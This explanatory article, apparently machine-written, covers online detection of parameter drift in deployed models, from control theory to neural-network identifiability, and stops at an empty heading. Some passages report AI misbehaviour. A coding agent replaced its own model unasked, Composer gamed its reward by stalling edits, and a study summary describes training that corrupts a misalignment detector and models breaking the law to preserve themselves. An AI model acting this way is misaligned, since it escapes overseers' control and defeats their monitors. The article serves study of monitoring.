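# Online detection of parameter drift in deployed learned models

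## What it means for a deployed model's parameters to drift

A learned model is a function that turns inputs into outputs using a set of numbers that training has fitted to data. These numbers are the model's parameters (usually called "weights" in neural networks), written together as θ. A small model may have two parameters, while a large language model may have billions. The developer evaluates the model before deployment, and the results hold for the parameter values at that time, written θ₀. Parameter drift is any later departure of θ from θ₀ in the deployed model, whether gradual or sudden, intended or not.

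Online detection means detecting parameter drift while the model is in use. Control engineers have long dealt with a similar problem, since motors, aircraft and chemical plants change as they age, and a controller tuned to the old behaviour may fail on the new. They built their tools mostly to find out whether the physical process had changed. Anyone who runs a learned model also needs to know whether the model itself has changed, and evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the other.

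### A motor and its model

Take a model that predicts the speed of an electric motor a tenth of a second ahead. The motor is here the *plant*, the engineers' word for the physical process that a model predicts or controls (the word stretches to social processes too). To a good approximation its speed obeys

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise

where y is the speed in radians per second and u the voltage. The number a gives the share of the speed that carries over from one instant to the next, so it falls when friction rises; b gives the push per volt. The model has the same form, with its own parameters in place of the physical ones:

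predicted y(t+1) = θ₁·y(t) + θ₂·u(t)

At evaluation, θ₁ and a are both 0.9, θ₂ and b are both 0.5, and the motor runs steadily at 120 when supplied with 24 volts. The table gives the first reading after each of three changes, without noise.

| What happens | θ₁ | a | Predicted | Observed | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 120.0 | 120.0 | 0 |
| The weights change | 0.91 | 0.90 | 121.2 | 120.0 | −1.2 |
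| The motor's bearings wear | 0.90 | 0.89 | 120.0 | 118.8 | −1.2 |
| The bearings wear and the weights follow | 0.89 | 0.89 | 118.8 | 118.8 | 0 |

The last column holds the *prediction error*, the observed output minus the output predicted just before anyone saw it. Control engineers call it the innovation. Subtracting one equation from the other shows why two quite different faults give the same −1.2:

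prediction error = (a − θ₁)·y + (b − θ₂)·u + noise

The parameters affect the prediction error only through the differences between their physical and learned values. A prediction error is therefore evidence that the model and the motor no longer match, but it is not by itself evidence of which one changed.

If a motor's bearings wear while the model's weights stay fixed, the result is *concept drift*, a change in the real relation between inputs and outcomes. (Running the same motor at 12 volts instead of 24 is neither concept drift nor parameter drift, since only the inputs differ.) If the weights are updated to match the worn motor, both kinds of drift have occurred, but the prediction errors look normal. Engineers build such systems on purpose. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026)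 reviews "digital twins", computer models that are continually updated with measurements from a physical system and whose predictions guide decisions about that system. When a twin tracks its machine well, its parameters have moved away from θ₀, and a monitor (the separate procedure that watches a deployed model and raises alarms) that relies on prediction errors will not detect the change.

An engineer can test each question more directly. She can estimate a and b from the recorded speeds and voltages without using the model. She can also run the model on stored inputs and compare its outputs with those from its evaluation, which doesn't require the motor.

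### The statistical vocabulary

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, so that healthy prediction errors scatter around zero by roughly that much. Its square, 0.36, is the variance, which is the average squared deviation from the mean. *Covariance* extends this to two quantities by averaging the product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. If someone estimates θ₁ and θ₂ from a motor that hardly changes speed, the errors of the two estimates have a negative covariance, because an overestimate of θ₁ can be offset by an underestimate of θ₂.

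The *likelihood* of a parameter value is the probability (for continuous measurements, the probability density) that the model assigns to the observed data under that value. With bell-shaped noise, the logarithm of the likelihood for one reading is −(prediction error)² / (2 × 0.36) plus a constant, so smaller errors mean higher likelihood. A *gradient* is the list of slopes of a quantity with respect to each parameter. The gradient of the log-likelihood for one observation is called the *score*. For the motor, the score has two components, the prediction error times y and the prediction error times u, each divided by 0.36. An error of −1.2 at 120 radians per second and 24 volts gives −400 and −80, so lowering either parameter would have made the reading more probable. When θ fits the motor, the scores average to zero.

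Under *Bayes' rule*, the odds on a hypothesis after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the observation's likelihoods under the hypothesis and its alternative. Suppose an operator puts the chance of a fault that shifts readings by −1.2 at one in a thousand. A reading of −1.2 is about 7.4 times as likely with the fault as without it, so it raises the probability of the fault to only 0.7 percent. Four such readings in a row raise it to 75 percent.

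An operator who has to act on a monitor's output needs an alarm threshold, and raising it makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The *false-alarm rate* is how often the monitor signals a change when there is none, and the *detection delay* is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. With ten readings a second, an alarm at any error beyond 1.2 catches the fault after two readings on average but also goes off falsely about every two seconds. Raising the threshold to 2.4 increases the time between false alarms to about 26 minutes and the average delay to 44 readings. These figures assume independent, bell-shaped noise, which real sensors often don't have, and there is little published experience for correcting them. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, found 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool,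 of which nine evaluate it in live production and 45 offer no formal evaluation.

### How weights come to change

The most deliberate cause of drift is continued training during deployment. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and uses these to adjust all the weights. The company then runs the new version through its test suites and deploys it if nothing has got significantly worse. One round takes about five hours. A provider may also replace a model without announcing it or changing the product name, which has the same effect for the customer.

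Quantisation changes nearly every weight at once, rounding each to one of a small set of values to save memory; a 4-bit format allows sixteen. A developer who evaluates the full-precision model but serves the rounded copy is serving parameters other than θ₀. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports perplexity along the straight line from a 4-bit copy to the original weights. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, and is higher when a language model predicts text worse. It fell from 11.34 to 10.30 on familiar text and from 28.54 to 26.02 on a separate word-prediction test, so rounding had raised it by about a tenth on both.

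Hardware faults are far more erratic. If a stray electrical disturbance flips the last bit of a weight of 0.5 stored in the usual 32-bit format, the value changes by about 0.00000006, but if it flips the leading bit of the exponent, the weight becomes 1.7 × 10³⁸. In chips that store weights as analogue quantities, such as the conductance of a memory cell, many weights instead decay slowly together.

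Someone with write access can also tamper with the parameters. In a stranger, more recent variant, the parameters change without anyone intending harm. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes how the security laboratory Irregular told a coding agent to repair an application that gave wrong answers. The agent retrained and replaced the language model inside it, though no one had asked for a new model.

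### What counts as a parameter

The definition is harder to apply to language models, because so much besides θ shapes their behaviour. Google's *Introducing mid-conversation instructions in the Gemini API* shows a troubleshooting assistant being told halfway through a session that a deployment freeze is in force. The next user asks for the command to deploy a release, and the assistant refuses. Its weights have not changed. Such instructions (the "system prompt") are inputs, so even a large change in behaviour that they cause is not parameter drift.

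The same goes for stored memories and retrieved documents. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* lists five components of an agent that can take lasting updates in deployment: the weights, the context window (the model's current input text), memory banks, the surrounding software and the tools. Only the weights are θ. MetaClaw, a research framework, updates both the system prompt and the weights. According to The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings*, a second language model turns each failed task into a rule and adds it to the system prompt, which leaves the agent's weights unchanged. Separately, the framework retrains the weights when the user's calendar shows a meeting. Either kind of update could make an evaluation of the agent out of date, but only retraining would show up in a comparison of θ with θ₀.

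The distinction between weights and other stored information matters because the remedies differ. An operator can delete a bad rule or document, but no one has a reliable way to remove one bad lesson from a network's weights. Add-on weights, which many updating methods store in a separate file, are part of θ whenever they are used in the calculation.

### What a monitor has access to

Parameter drift is easiest to detect when the operator can read the weights. The operator computes a checksum, a short number derived from all the bits of a file, at evaluation and again during use. If the two checksums differ, θ has changed. With a cryptographic checksum such as SHA-256, changing any bit changes the result, barring coincidences too rare to matter. This check requires no statistics and does not involve the plant.

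A checksum does not measure how large or important a parameter change is. It changes whether the last bit of one parameter flips or the whole model is retrained. It also changes when two hidden units of a neural network are swapped along with their connections, even though every output stays the same. Judging whether a change matters requires estimating its effect on the model's behaviour. For a model that learns continually, a checksum alarm is useless on its own because every authorised update sets it off. However, a log with a checksum for each authorised version will still expose unauthorised changes.

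The check also has to cover the parameters used in computation, which may differ from those on disk. Rounding a weight to a 4-bit grid discards its exact position between neighbouring grid values, and Liu and colleagues use that discarded interval to store new knowledge. If the motor model's grid held 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, then θ₁ could move from 0.90 to 0.91, the drift in the table, and still round to 0.9. In published language models, they stored between 83 and 99 percent of a collection of new facts this way, and re-rounding the altered weights still gave the released codes. Over one full cycle of updates, the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, dropped by 13.7 points. They state that the release's validation does not carry over to the updated model. A checksum of the released file would miss these changes unless it also covered the separate update file or the weights in working memory.

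A monitor that cannot read the weights but knows the model's structure, inputs and outputs has to infer θ. For the motor model, two queries are enough. Given a speed of 0 and 24 volts, it predicts 12, so θ₂ is 0.5. Given a speed of 120 and 24 volts, it predicts 121.2, so θ₁ is 0.91. No number of queries can determine billions of weights this precisely, and even the motor model's parameters are harder to infer when the monitor can only observe inputs, not choose them.

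Parameter drift is hardest to identify for a customer who sees only the outputs of a model of unknown structure, behind a system prompt that the provider may edit. They can establish that the answers have changed, but they may never be able to tell from the answers alone whether the change was in θ, the prompt, or some software in between.

### Do evaluations expire?

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (7 January 2026), argues that testing by a government institute works because users later get the same model that the evaluators examined. A model that learns from its users keeps changing after the evaluation, so the evaluators' report no longer describes the model in use. In the post's hypothetical example, a coding assistant learns from feedback. Users often push back when it refuses a request, and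 most of them have legitimate reasons, so the updates gradually teach it to refuse less. The test of its refusals then no longer applies, even though no one attacked the model. Continuous testing is only a partial solution, because the tests may enter the training data and teach the model to pass them.

The argument shows that old evidence stops covering the model, but it takes experiments to show that the model gets worse. *SafeAnchor (2026)* reports that training Llama-2-7B-Chat on one specialist field after another by a standard method cut its safety score by 47.8 points, from about 91 to about 44. This is a small model from 2023, and the training included nothing to protect the score. A method designed to protect it kept 93 percent of the original score. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, 2026) also treats the loss of safety behaviour as a risk, even when the training data are harmless. Ordinary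 updates can therefore do serious damage, and how much they do depends heavily on how the developer trains the model.

Evaluating every version before release, as Cursor does, helps but did not catch everything. At one stage, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The rate of edits fell steeply, and Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with revealing the problem. Evaluation is even harder for models that control robots, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety (2026)* calls exhaustive retesting of them impractical given the range of possible inputs.

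The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative added in January that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models, and its author thought it fairly far off. For the flagship models of the large laboratories the first half of that still seems right in late 2026. In June *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains (2026)* described current language models as largely static, because learning new tasks tends to overwrite old abilities. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, written after the July attack in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, found that what passes for continual learning consists of text files that software places in the model's context. OpenAI was still issuing numbered versions in November, GPT-6.2 Astra among them, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).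 (Numbered versions do not prove that nothing changes between them.)

The statement is now out of date for models below the frontier. Composer is a widely used commercial product, and Inc. Russia reports on Trajectory, a start-up whose platform retrains customers' open models on feedback from live use. In one preprint, a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) gives the best gain as 6.6 points on mathematics problems. It also reports that each session started from the original weights, so no changes accumulated, and that no one had replicated the result. It is unclear whether frontier models will also start updating their weights from deployment. Some people at the laboratories are betting that long enough context windows will make such updates unnecessary, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough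 will be AIs learning on the job*.

### The alignment-drift hypothesis

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal describe a stronger claim than expiry, the alignment drift hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a system that begins aligned, meaning that it behaves according to its developers' specification, will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and imperfect tests. These modifications include changes to an agent's memory, so the hypothesis covers more than changes to θ.

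The argument is by analogy with thermodynamics. Aligned weights are a specific arrangement, like heat concentrated in a warm pot, and random disturbance tends to scatter such arrangements. Selection can counteract this, but the tests it relies on may become less reliable with use. Clymer and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of four numbers: capability, alignment, and the bias and noise of a misalignment detector. Training rewards capability and *reported* alignment, and occasionally lowers real alignment slightly. Each time the detector reports a problem, the gradient update improves the report partly by raising alignment and partly by raising the detector's bias. After many rounds, the detector can report full alignment for a model that has lost half of it. When they added a penalty for corrupting the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero. Even if the hypothesis is wrong,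 an operator who retrains a model against its monitor's alarms is also training it to avoid setting them off.

They raise the main objection themselves, which is that a misaligned model that passes every test is also a very specific arrangement of parameters, so there is no obvious reason for drift to lead to it. Their reply is a "counting argument" that needs three things to be true. Hidden misalignment must occupy far more of the parameter space than alignment does, paths along which performance stays good must connect the two regions, and long training must tend to end up in the larger region. As far as they know, nobody has tested any of these.

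Drift might also be too slow to matter. In a simulation of 10,000 agents, where developers removed every detectably misaligned one, the fast drifters disappeared first and alignment declined only with the logarithm of the number of steps. How much alignment was lost before the decline levelled off depended strongly on how many slow drifters there were at the start. One reader of the post objected that damage to fine-tuning should return a model to the habits of its original text training, perhaps incoherent but without new goals. The reader also argued that misbehaviour learned from rewards for finishing tasks is a predictable result of those rewards and should hardly be called drift. It is still parameter drift under the definition used for θ and θ₀, whatever its cause.

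Clymer and colleagues judge that the evidence so far leans against the hypothesis for current models, and they guess that it will prove either inaccurate or unproblematic. In a quick experiment, they trained two models on neutral instruction-following data and then gave them chances to break the law to preserve themselves. Llama-3-70B-instruct barely changed. Misalignment in GPT-4o-mini rose and then fell, which the hypothesis does not predict, and they could not explain why the two models differed.

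## Which parameter changes can be seen in data

Two queries were enough to recover both parameters of the motor model, but only because the person making them could choose the speed and the voltage. A monitor that records only ordinary use cannot choose its inputs, so some parameter changes do not show up in its data. Whether a change shows up depends partly on the model's equations (identifiability) and partly on the inputs (excitation).

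### Identifiability

A parameter is *identifiable* if only one value of it is consistent with unlimited data of the kind the monitor collects. *On structural and practical identifiability* (2021) defines this formally as the condition that if two sets of parameters p and p′ give the same output, y(p) = y(p′), they have the same value for that parameter, pᵢ = pᵢ′. If this holds only for p′ close to p, the parameter is *locally* identifiable.

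Villaverde (2018), in *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems*, gives a medical example. In a model of blood sugar, one parameter sets how fast the pancreas secretes insulin and another sets insulin sensitivity, which is how strongly insulin lowers blood sugar. If doctors measure blood sugar and the mass of insulin-producing cells but not insulin, halving the sensitivity and doubling the secretion rate leaves every measured curve unchanged, so only the product of the two parameters is identifiable. Sampling blood more often or for longer cannot separate them, though measuring insulin might. Villaverde contrasts this with *practical* unidentifiability, where the equations would allow the parameters to be identified but the data are too few or too noisy, so better data do help.

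### Excitation

Write the motor model's two inputs, speed and voltage, as a list φ = (y, u), which engineers call the *regressor*. If the parameters change by δ = (δ₁, δ₂), the prediction changes by φᵀδ = δ₁·y + δ₂·u. Squaring these changes and adding them up over a window of readings gives

Σ (φᵀδ)² = δᵀ (Σ φφᵀ) δ

where φφᵀ, the *outer product*, is the table of all products of two entries of φ (here y², yu, uy and u²). A parameter change is invisible in the window exactly when this sum is zero. So, noise aside, every change is visible if and only if the matrix Σφφᵀ is *positive definite*, which means that the right-hand side is positive for every δ except zero.

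Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, define *persistent excitation* by requiring this all the time. There must be a window length and two positive numbers α and β such that

αI ≤ Σ φφᵀ ≤ βI

in every window of that length, where I is the identity matrix. The lower bound guarantees some minimum of information about every combination of parameters, and the upper bound stops the inputs from growing without limit.

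Drift detection depends on the condition's requirement that inputs be informative in every window. If a single input shrinks as 1/√k, the condition fails, but the sum of its squares, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is still infinite, so an estimator can determine a constant parameter. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) covers this case for stable linear systems whose unknown parameters stay constant. This doesn't help with drift, because old readings describe the old parameters, and if θ changes after the inputs have faded, new readings won't reveal the change.

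The motor fails the test when it runs steadily at 120 radians per second on 24 volts. Raising θ₁ by 0.01 adds 1.2 to the prediction and lowering θ₂ by 0.05 subtracts 1.2, so the prediction stays the same. Letting the motor settle at 12 volts doesn't help, because its steady speed is always five times the voltage. The change affects predictions only while the speed is adjusting to a new voltage. For example, when the voltage has dropped to 12 but the speed is still 120, the altered model predicts 114.6 instead of 114. Changes in the physical parameters are just as hard to see at steady speed, since a motor with a = 0.91 and b = 0.45 settles at the same speeds as the original.

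Estimating more parameters requires more varied inputs. According to Goel and colleagues, one sine wave is enough for two parameters, and white noise (a signal whose successive values are random and unrelated) is enough for any number. When they fed three sine waves into a system with ten parameters, the data carried information about only six directions in parameter space. They also prove that, without noise, a standard estimator's prediction error shrinks to zero whether or not the inputs are exciting. In one example, a system of the same form as the motor, two unexciting inputs led the estimator to different wrong parameter values, although the prediction error shrank to zero in both cases.

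Good control makes matters worse. Schlor, Solowjow and Trimpe (2022), in *Parameter Filter-based Event-triggered Learning*, point out that a well-regulated system barely moves, so its data are mostly noise, yet shaking it to learn more spoils the control. Their compromise, which they tried on a simulated DC motor, is to leave the system alone until the estimated parameters differ significantly from the model's, and only then to excite it on purpose. This is sensible, but a change that is invisible in normal running would never set off the trigger. (Feedback from a model's outputs to its inputs can also destroy identifiability, and so can noisy input sensors.)

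### Parameters as a hidden state

Control engineers knew this condition in another form. A system is *observable*, in the sense that Rudolf Kalman introduced in 1960, if one can work out its internal state from its outputs. Villaverde treats identifiability as a special case, in which the parameters are extra state variables that happen not to move. For the motor model the hidden state is θ itself:

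θ(t+1) = θ(t)

output(t+1) = φ(t)ᵀ θ(t) + noise

*Covariance-Intersection-based Distributed Kalman Filtering* (2025) gives a general observability criterion for systems that change over time. The sum of ΦᵀYᵀYΦ over a window must be at least a fixed positive multiple of I, where the matrix Φ carries the state from the start of the window to a later moment and the matrix Y turns the state into a measurement. When the state is a set of constant parameters, Φ is the identity and Y is φᵀ, so the sum reduces to Σφφᵀ. Excitation is therefore equivalent to observability of the parameters. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) relies on a two-sided form of this bound to guarantee that the filter inside a recommender system is stable.

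For a machine with fixed linear equations, the equations alone determine whether its state is observable. Parameter observability also depends on the inputs, which are part of φ. This matters to a monitor because a change in workload can make parameters observable or unobservable even when the machine and the model stay the same.

### Two inputs that always agree

The smallest failure needs no moving parts. Suppose a model predicts a building's cooling load in kilowatts from thermometers on its east and west walls:

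predicted load = θ₁·x₁ + θ₂·x₂, with θ₀ = (0.4, 1.4)

During overcast weeks both thermometers show the same temperature x, and the prediction is (θ₁ + θ₂)·x. All four entries of each outer product are x², so multiplying it by the change δ = (1, −1) always gives zero. Only θ₁ + θ₂ is identifiable. If the parameters move to (0.9, 0.9), their sum is still 1.8, and both versions predict 36 kilowatts at 20 degrees. On a sunny morning with 30 degrees on the east wall and 20 on the west, the original model predicts 40 kilowatts and the altered one predicts 45.

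Goel and colleagues ran a standard estimator on this case, with true parameters of 0.4 and 1.4 and two inputs that were always equal. Because both parameter estimates started at zero, they had to stay equal to each other, and the only equal values with the correct sum of 1.8 are 0.9 and 0.9.

An operator also can't use data from the overcast weeks to detect a change in the building, rather than the model, if its physical coefficients a and b change but their sum stays the same. She can test the model at any time by feeding it unequal temperatures, but she has to wait for sunny weather to test the building.

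### Network symmetries

The cooling model needs special inputs to hide a change. Neural networks allow changes that no input can reveal. The smallest example has one hidden unit of the ReLU type, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero:

output = w₂ · max(0, w₁·x)

Multiplying w₁ by a positive constant and dividing w₂ by it has no effect, because the constant passes through the max and cancels.

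| Change | w₁ | w₂ | Output at x = 1 | Distance from original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Rescaling by 10 | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 18.2 |
| Small edit | 2 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 0.1 |

In a larger network, the same rescaling works for every hidden unit if you also rescale its bias, the constant it adds before the max. Swapping hidden units within a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the network's output unchanged, so a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) explains that swapping works in many kinds of network, while rescaling is more specific to ReLU and similar units.

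Comparing weights therefore gives a large distance for a change that has no effect on the outputs and a tiny one for a change that raises every positive output by 3 percent. Weights are still the right thing to compare when the operator wants to know whether anyone has altered the stored model, and an unexplained rescaling is worth investigating even if every output stays the same. To check whether the evaluation results still describe the model's behaviour, the operator should compare outputs.

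A model that keeps learning is an exception. One step of plain gradient descent changes the product w₁·w₂ roughly in proportion to w₁² + w₂², which is 13 for the original weights and about 400 for the rescaled ones. Two copies that agree on every input today would therefore give different outputs after the next update, because the product would change about 31 times as much in the rescaled copy.

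These symmetries hide relatively few directions of parameter change. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that if a ReLU network has at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer, the maximum number of independent directions in which small changes alter its function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For a network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs, that is 794,010 of 795,010. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, and although each such architecture has a region of weights with no redundancy beyond these symmetries, training may not end up there. Grillo and Montúfar also construct regions where further redundancies remain even though every unit is needed. *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) describes another source of redundancy, which is that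 a trained network may contain units that contribute nothing to the output. For transformers, the architecture behind language models, Grillo and Montúfar note that researchers have only begun to classify the symmetries.

### The Fisher information matrix

A much larger number of changes are visible in principle but barely so in practice. The *Fisher information matrix* measures how visible each one is. It is the average outer product of the score with itself:

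F = average of (score · scoreᵀ)

For the motor model, whose noise variance is 0.36, the Fisher information F is the average of φφᵀ/0.36. Excitation therefore means that the readings carry Fisher information about every combination of parameters. If the parameters change by a small δ, the log-likelihood of each reading is higher under the new values than under the old by about ½·δᵀFδ on average. Halving this difference doubles the number of readings a monitor needs to detect the change.

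The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the information each reading provides about changes along its direction. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) calls directions with large eigenvalues stiff and those with small ones sloppy. If an eigenvalue is zero, the likelihood is flat along that direction, and no amount of such data will distinguish parameter values that differ only along it.

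In the building example, suppose that the wall temperatures stay around 20 degrees, that each thermometer typically differs by 0.1 degrees from the mean of the two, and that the measured load has noise with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt. The eigenvalue is about 800 in the direction (1, 1) and 0.02 in the direction (1, −1). If both physical coefficients rise by 0.5, the load jumps by 20 kilowatts and the first reading shows it. If a rises by 0.5 and b falls by 0.5, the load changes by only about 0.1 kilowatts, and detecting the change at three standard errors takes about 900 readings. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) calls a model sloppy when the ratio between its eigenvalues is less than about 1/1000. The ratio here is about 1/40,000, but the coefficients are still identifiable. If θ changes instead of the physical coefficients, a monitor that can replay the same temperatures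 through the model avoids the measurement noise and would detect the 0.1-kilowatt change on the first pair of unequal temperatures.

Neural networks are extremely sloppy. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the eigenvalues are vanishingly small in typical networks, and that symmetries make many of them exactly zero. The paper attributes much of this to the data. In collections of images, text and sounds, the eigenvalues of the inputs' correlation matrix fall off steeply. For a linear model, that matrix is Σφφᵀ divided by the number of readings, so poor excitation is normal in real data. The paper also describes experiments in which networks with 0.6 to 50 million weights followed similar paths during training, so that 50 dimensions captured 98 percent of the distances between their predictions.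 This may help a monitor, since ordinary retraining probably moves the outputs in a few familiar directions, while a flipped bit need not.

The full matrix is impractical for large models, since a billion weights would need 10¹⁸ entries. A common approximation keeps only the diagonal, which has one number per weight. In the building example both diagonal entries are about 400, so this approximation makes each coefficient look well determined and misses the one direction in which changes barely show in the data. F also applies only to small changes around the current parameters and to the inputs it is averaged over. Including a few sunny mornings in that average would greatly increase the 0.02.

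### Choosing what to monitor

An operator can monitor a deployed model's function by replaying stored inputs from the evaluation. Harmless rescalings then cause no alarms, but this check can also miss many other parameter changes. With 1,000 test images, the network with 795,010 parameters produces 10,000 numbers, so there are at least 785,010 independent directions in which a small parameter change leaves all of them the same, to a first approximation. Rescalings account for only 1,000 of those directions. An accidental change to many weights is unlikely to leave every output the same. However, someone who knows the test images could design a change that does, and continued training that rewards passing the tests might also produce one.

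Another option is to track a combination of parameters, which may be identifiable even when the single parameters are not, as *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries* (2026) notes. One can track a + b for the building from overcast weeks, or θ₁ + θ₂ from the model's recorded outputs. A change that preserves the sum cannot be detected until the temperatures differ. When the weights of a ReLU network are readable, *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) offers a representation with one entry for each path through the network. The product of the weights along a path, such as the 6 in the one-unit example, does not change under rescaling. But the representation can be very large, since the network with 1,000 hidden units has 7.84 million paths from input to output, and a second hidden layer of the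 same size would raise that to 7.84 billion.

Many networks end in a linear layer, whose output is a weighted sum of the last hidden units' values h. The linear theory applies to this layer with h in place of φ, including the test on Σhhᵀ, so the last layer is convenient to test statistically. But if w₁ goes from 2 to 4 while w₂ stays at 3, every positive output doubles and a check of w₂ shows no change. An estimator that fits w₂ to the model's outputs, assuming the hidden unit is unchanged, gives 6, so it detects the change but attributes it to the wrong layer. (Fitted to real outcomes instead, it would measure concept drift.) Checking any other subset of the weights has the same weakness, because the remaining weights can change unobserved.

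Any method that works from outputs can miss a parameter change that affects only inputs that have not yet occurred. Suppose a network contains a hidden unit that computes max(0, x − 100), and x has never exceeded 50. The unit has always output zero, so the score for its outgoing weight is zero on every recorded input, and so is the Fisher information. That weight could change from 1 to 50 without affecting any output until x exceeds 100. At x = 101, the unit would add 50 instead of 1. Comparing the weights would reveal the change. Running the model at x = 101 would also reveal it, but only if someone thought to test that input.

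## Tracking parameters recursively

If the inputs vary enough to reveal a parameter, a monitor can estimate it and revise the estimate with every new observation. The methods for this are old. Gauss described recursive least squares in 1821, Plackett rediscovered it in 1950, and Kalman published his filter in 1960. They all have the same form:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × prediction error

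Recursive estimators differ in how they set the gain. Write c for the coefficients to be estimated, ĉ for their current estimate, φ for the regressor and z for the corresponding output. The algebra is the same whichever outputs the operator supplies, but the meaning of c depends on them. If she pairs the motor's speeds and voltages with the next measured speed, c is (a, b), and a lasting shift in ĉ is evidence of concept drift. If she pairs them with the model's predictions, c is θ, and a shift is evidence of parameter drift. When the bearings wear, the estimate from measured speeds moves to 0.89, while the estimate from predictions stays at 0.90.

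### Recursive least squares

Least squares chooses the ĉ that minimises the sum of squared errors, Σ(z − φᵀĉ)². Setting the gradient of this sum to zero gives

S·ĉ = Σ φz, where S = Σ φφᵀ

S is the matrix that has to be positive definite for every change to be visible. A new observation adds one term to each sum, so S(t) = S(t−1) + φφᵀ and

S(t)·ĉ(t) = S(t−1)·ĉ(t−1) + φz

Now replace S(t−1) with S(t) − φφᵀ and multiply both sides by P(t), the inverse of S(t):

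ĉ(t) = ĉ(t−1) + P(t)φ · (z − φᵀĉ(t−1))

The bracket is the prediction error, and P(t)φ is the gain, which sets how far each coefficient moves per unit of error. P multiplied by the noise variance is the covariance of the errors in ĉ, so coefficients that the data have already pinned down move little. Inverting S at every step would be slow, but a standard identity updates P directly:

P(t) = P(t−1) − P(t−1)φφᵀP(t−1) / (1 + φᵀP(t−1)φ)

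The recursion needs starting values for ĉ and P. A monitor of θ can start ĉ at θ₀, with a small P if the operator trusts that value and a large P otherwise.

In the simplest case there is one coefficient and φ is always 1, so each output is the coefficient plus noise. S is then the number of observations, the gain is 1/t, and ĉ is the running average. This average is ideal for a constant coefficient but tracks a changing one poorly. If the coefficient jumps after 10,000 observations, the average needs another 10,000 to move halfway to the new value. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (Lai and Bernstein, 2023) attributes this slowness to the eigenvalues of P, which can only shrink as data accumulate.

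### The forgetting factor

The usual remedy is to multiply each squared error by a forgetting factor λ, slightly below 1, once for every time step since the observation. The sums change only in that the old total is multiplied by λ before the new term is added, so S(t) = λS(t−1) + φφᵀ. The weights 1, λ, λ², … add up to 1/(1−λ), which is roughly the number of recent observations the estimate depends on. This is about 100 for λ = 0.99, or ten seconds of motor readings, and about 10,000 for λ = 0.9999, or 17 minutes. Goel and colleagues give 0.99 to 0.9999 as the usual range, and add that performance is often extremely sensitive to λ and that engineers typically find a good value by trial and error.

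In the one-coefficient case the gain now settles at 1 − λ instead of falling to zero. After a jump, each observation multiplies the remaining gap between the estimate and the coefficient by λ. But the estimate stays noisy, because with λ = 0.99 it averages over about 100 observations, however many the operator has collected. Even when the coefficient is constant, the standard deviation of the estimate is 7 percent of that of the measurement noise.

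### The Kalman filter

A forgetting factor is a rule of thumb. The Kalman filter starts from an explicit model of how the coefficients move:

c(t+1) = c(t) + random step, with covariance Q

z(t) = φ(t)ᵀc(t) + noise, with variance R

The first line describes a *random walk*, in which every step is independent of the ones before. Q determines how far the coefficients tend to drift between observations. Stenlund and Gustafsson's *Avoiding Windup in Recursive Parameter Estimation* uses this model as a common framework for the whole family of methods. The filter makes six calculations for each observation.

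| Calculation | What it does |
|---|---|
| M = P + Q | Widens the uncertainty, since c may have moved |
| e = z − φᵀĉ | Finds the prediction error |
| V = φᵀMφ + R | Gives the variance to expect in e: one part from uncertain coefficients, one from noise |
| K = Mφ / V | Sets the gain |
| new ĉ = ĉ + K·e | Corrects the estimate |
| new P = M − K·φᵀM | Narrows the uncertainty |

The gain K is a regression slope. Its numerator Mφ is the covariance between the coefficients and the output, and its denominator V is the variance of the prediction error. If noise accounts for most of V, the gain is small and the error barely changes the coefficient estimates.

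With Q = 0 and R = 1, these are the equations of recursive least squares. Setting Q = (1/λ − 1)·P instead makes M equal to P/λ, which reproduces the forgetting factor. Using a forgetting factor therefore amounts to assuming that coefficients drift fastest in the directions where the data constrain them least. This assumption has no physical basis, and it causes trouble when the inputs stop varying.

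### Speed against precision

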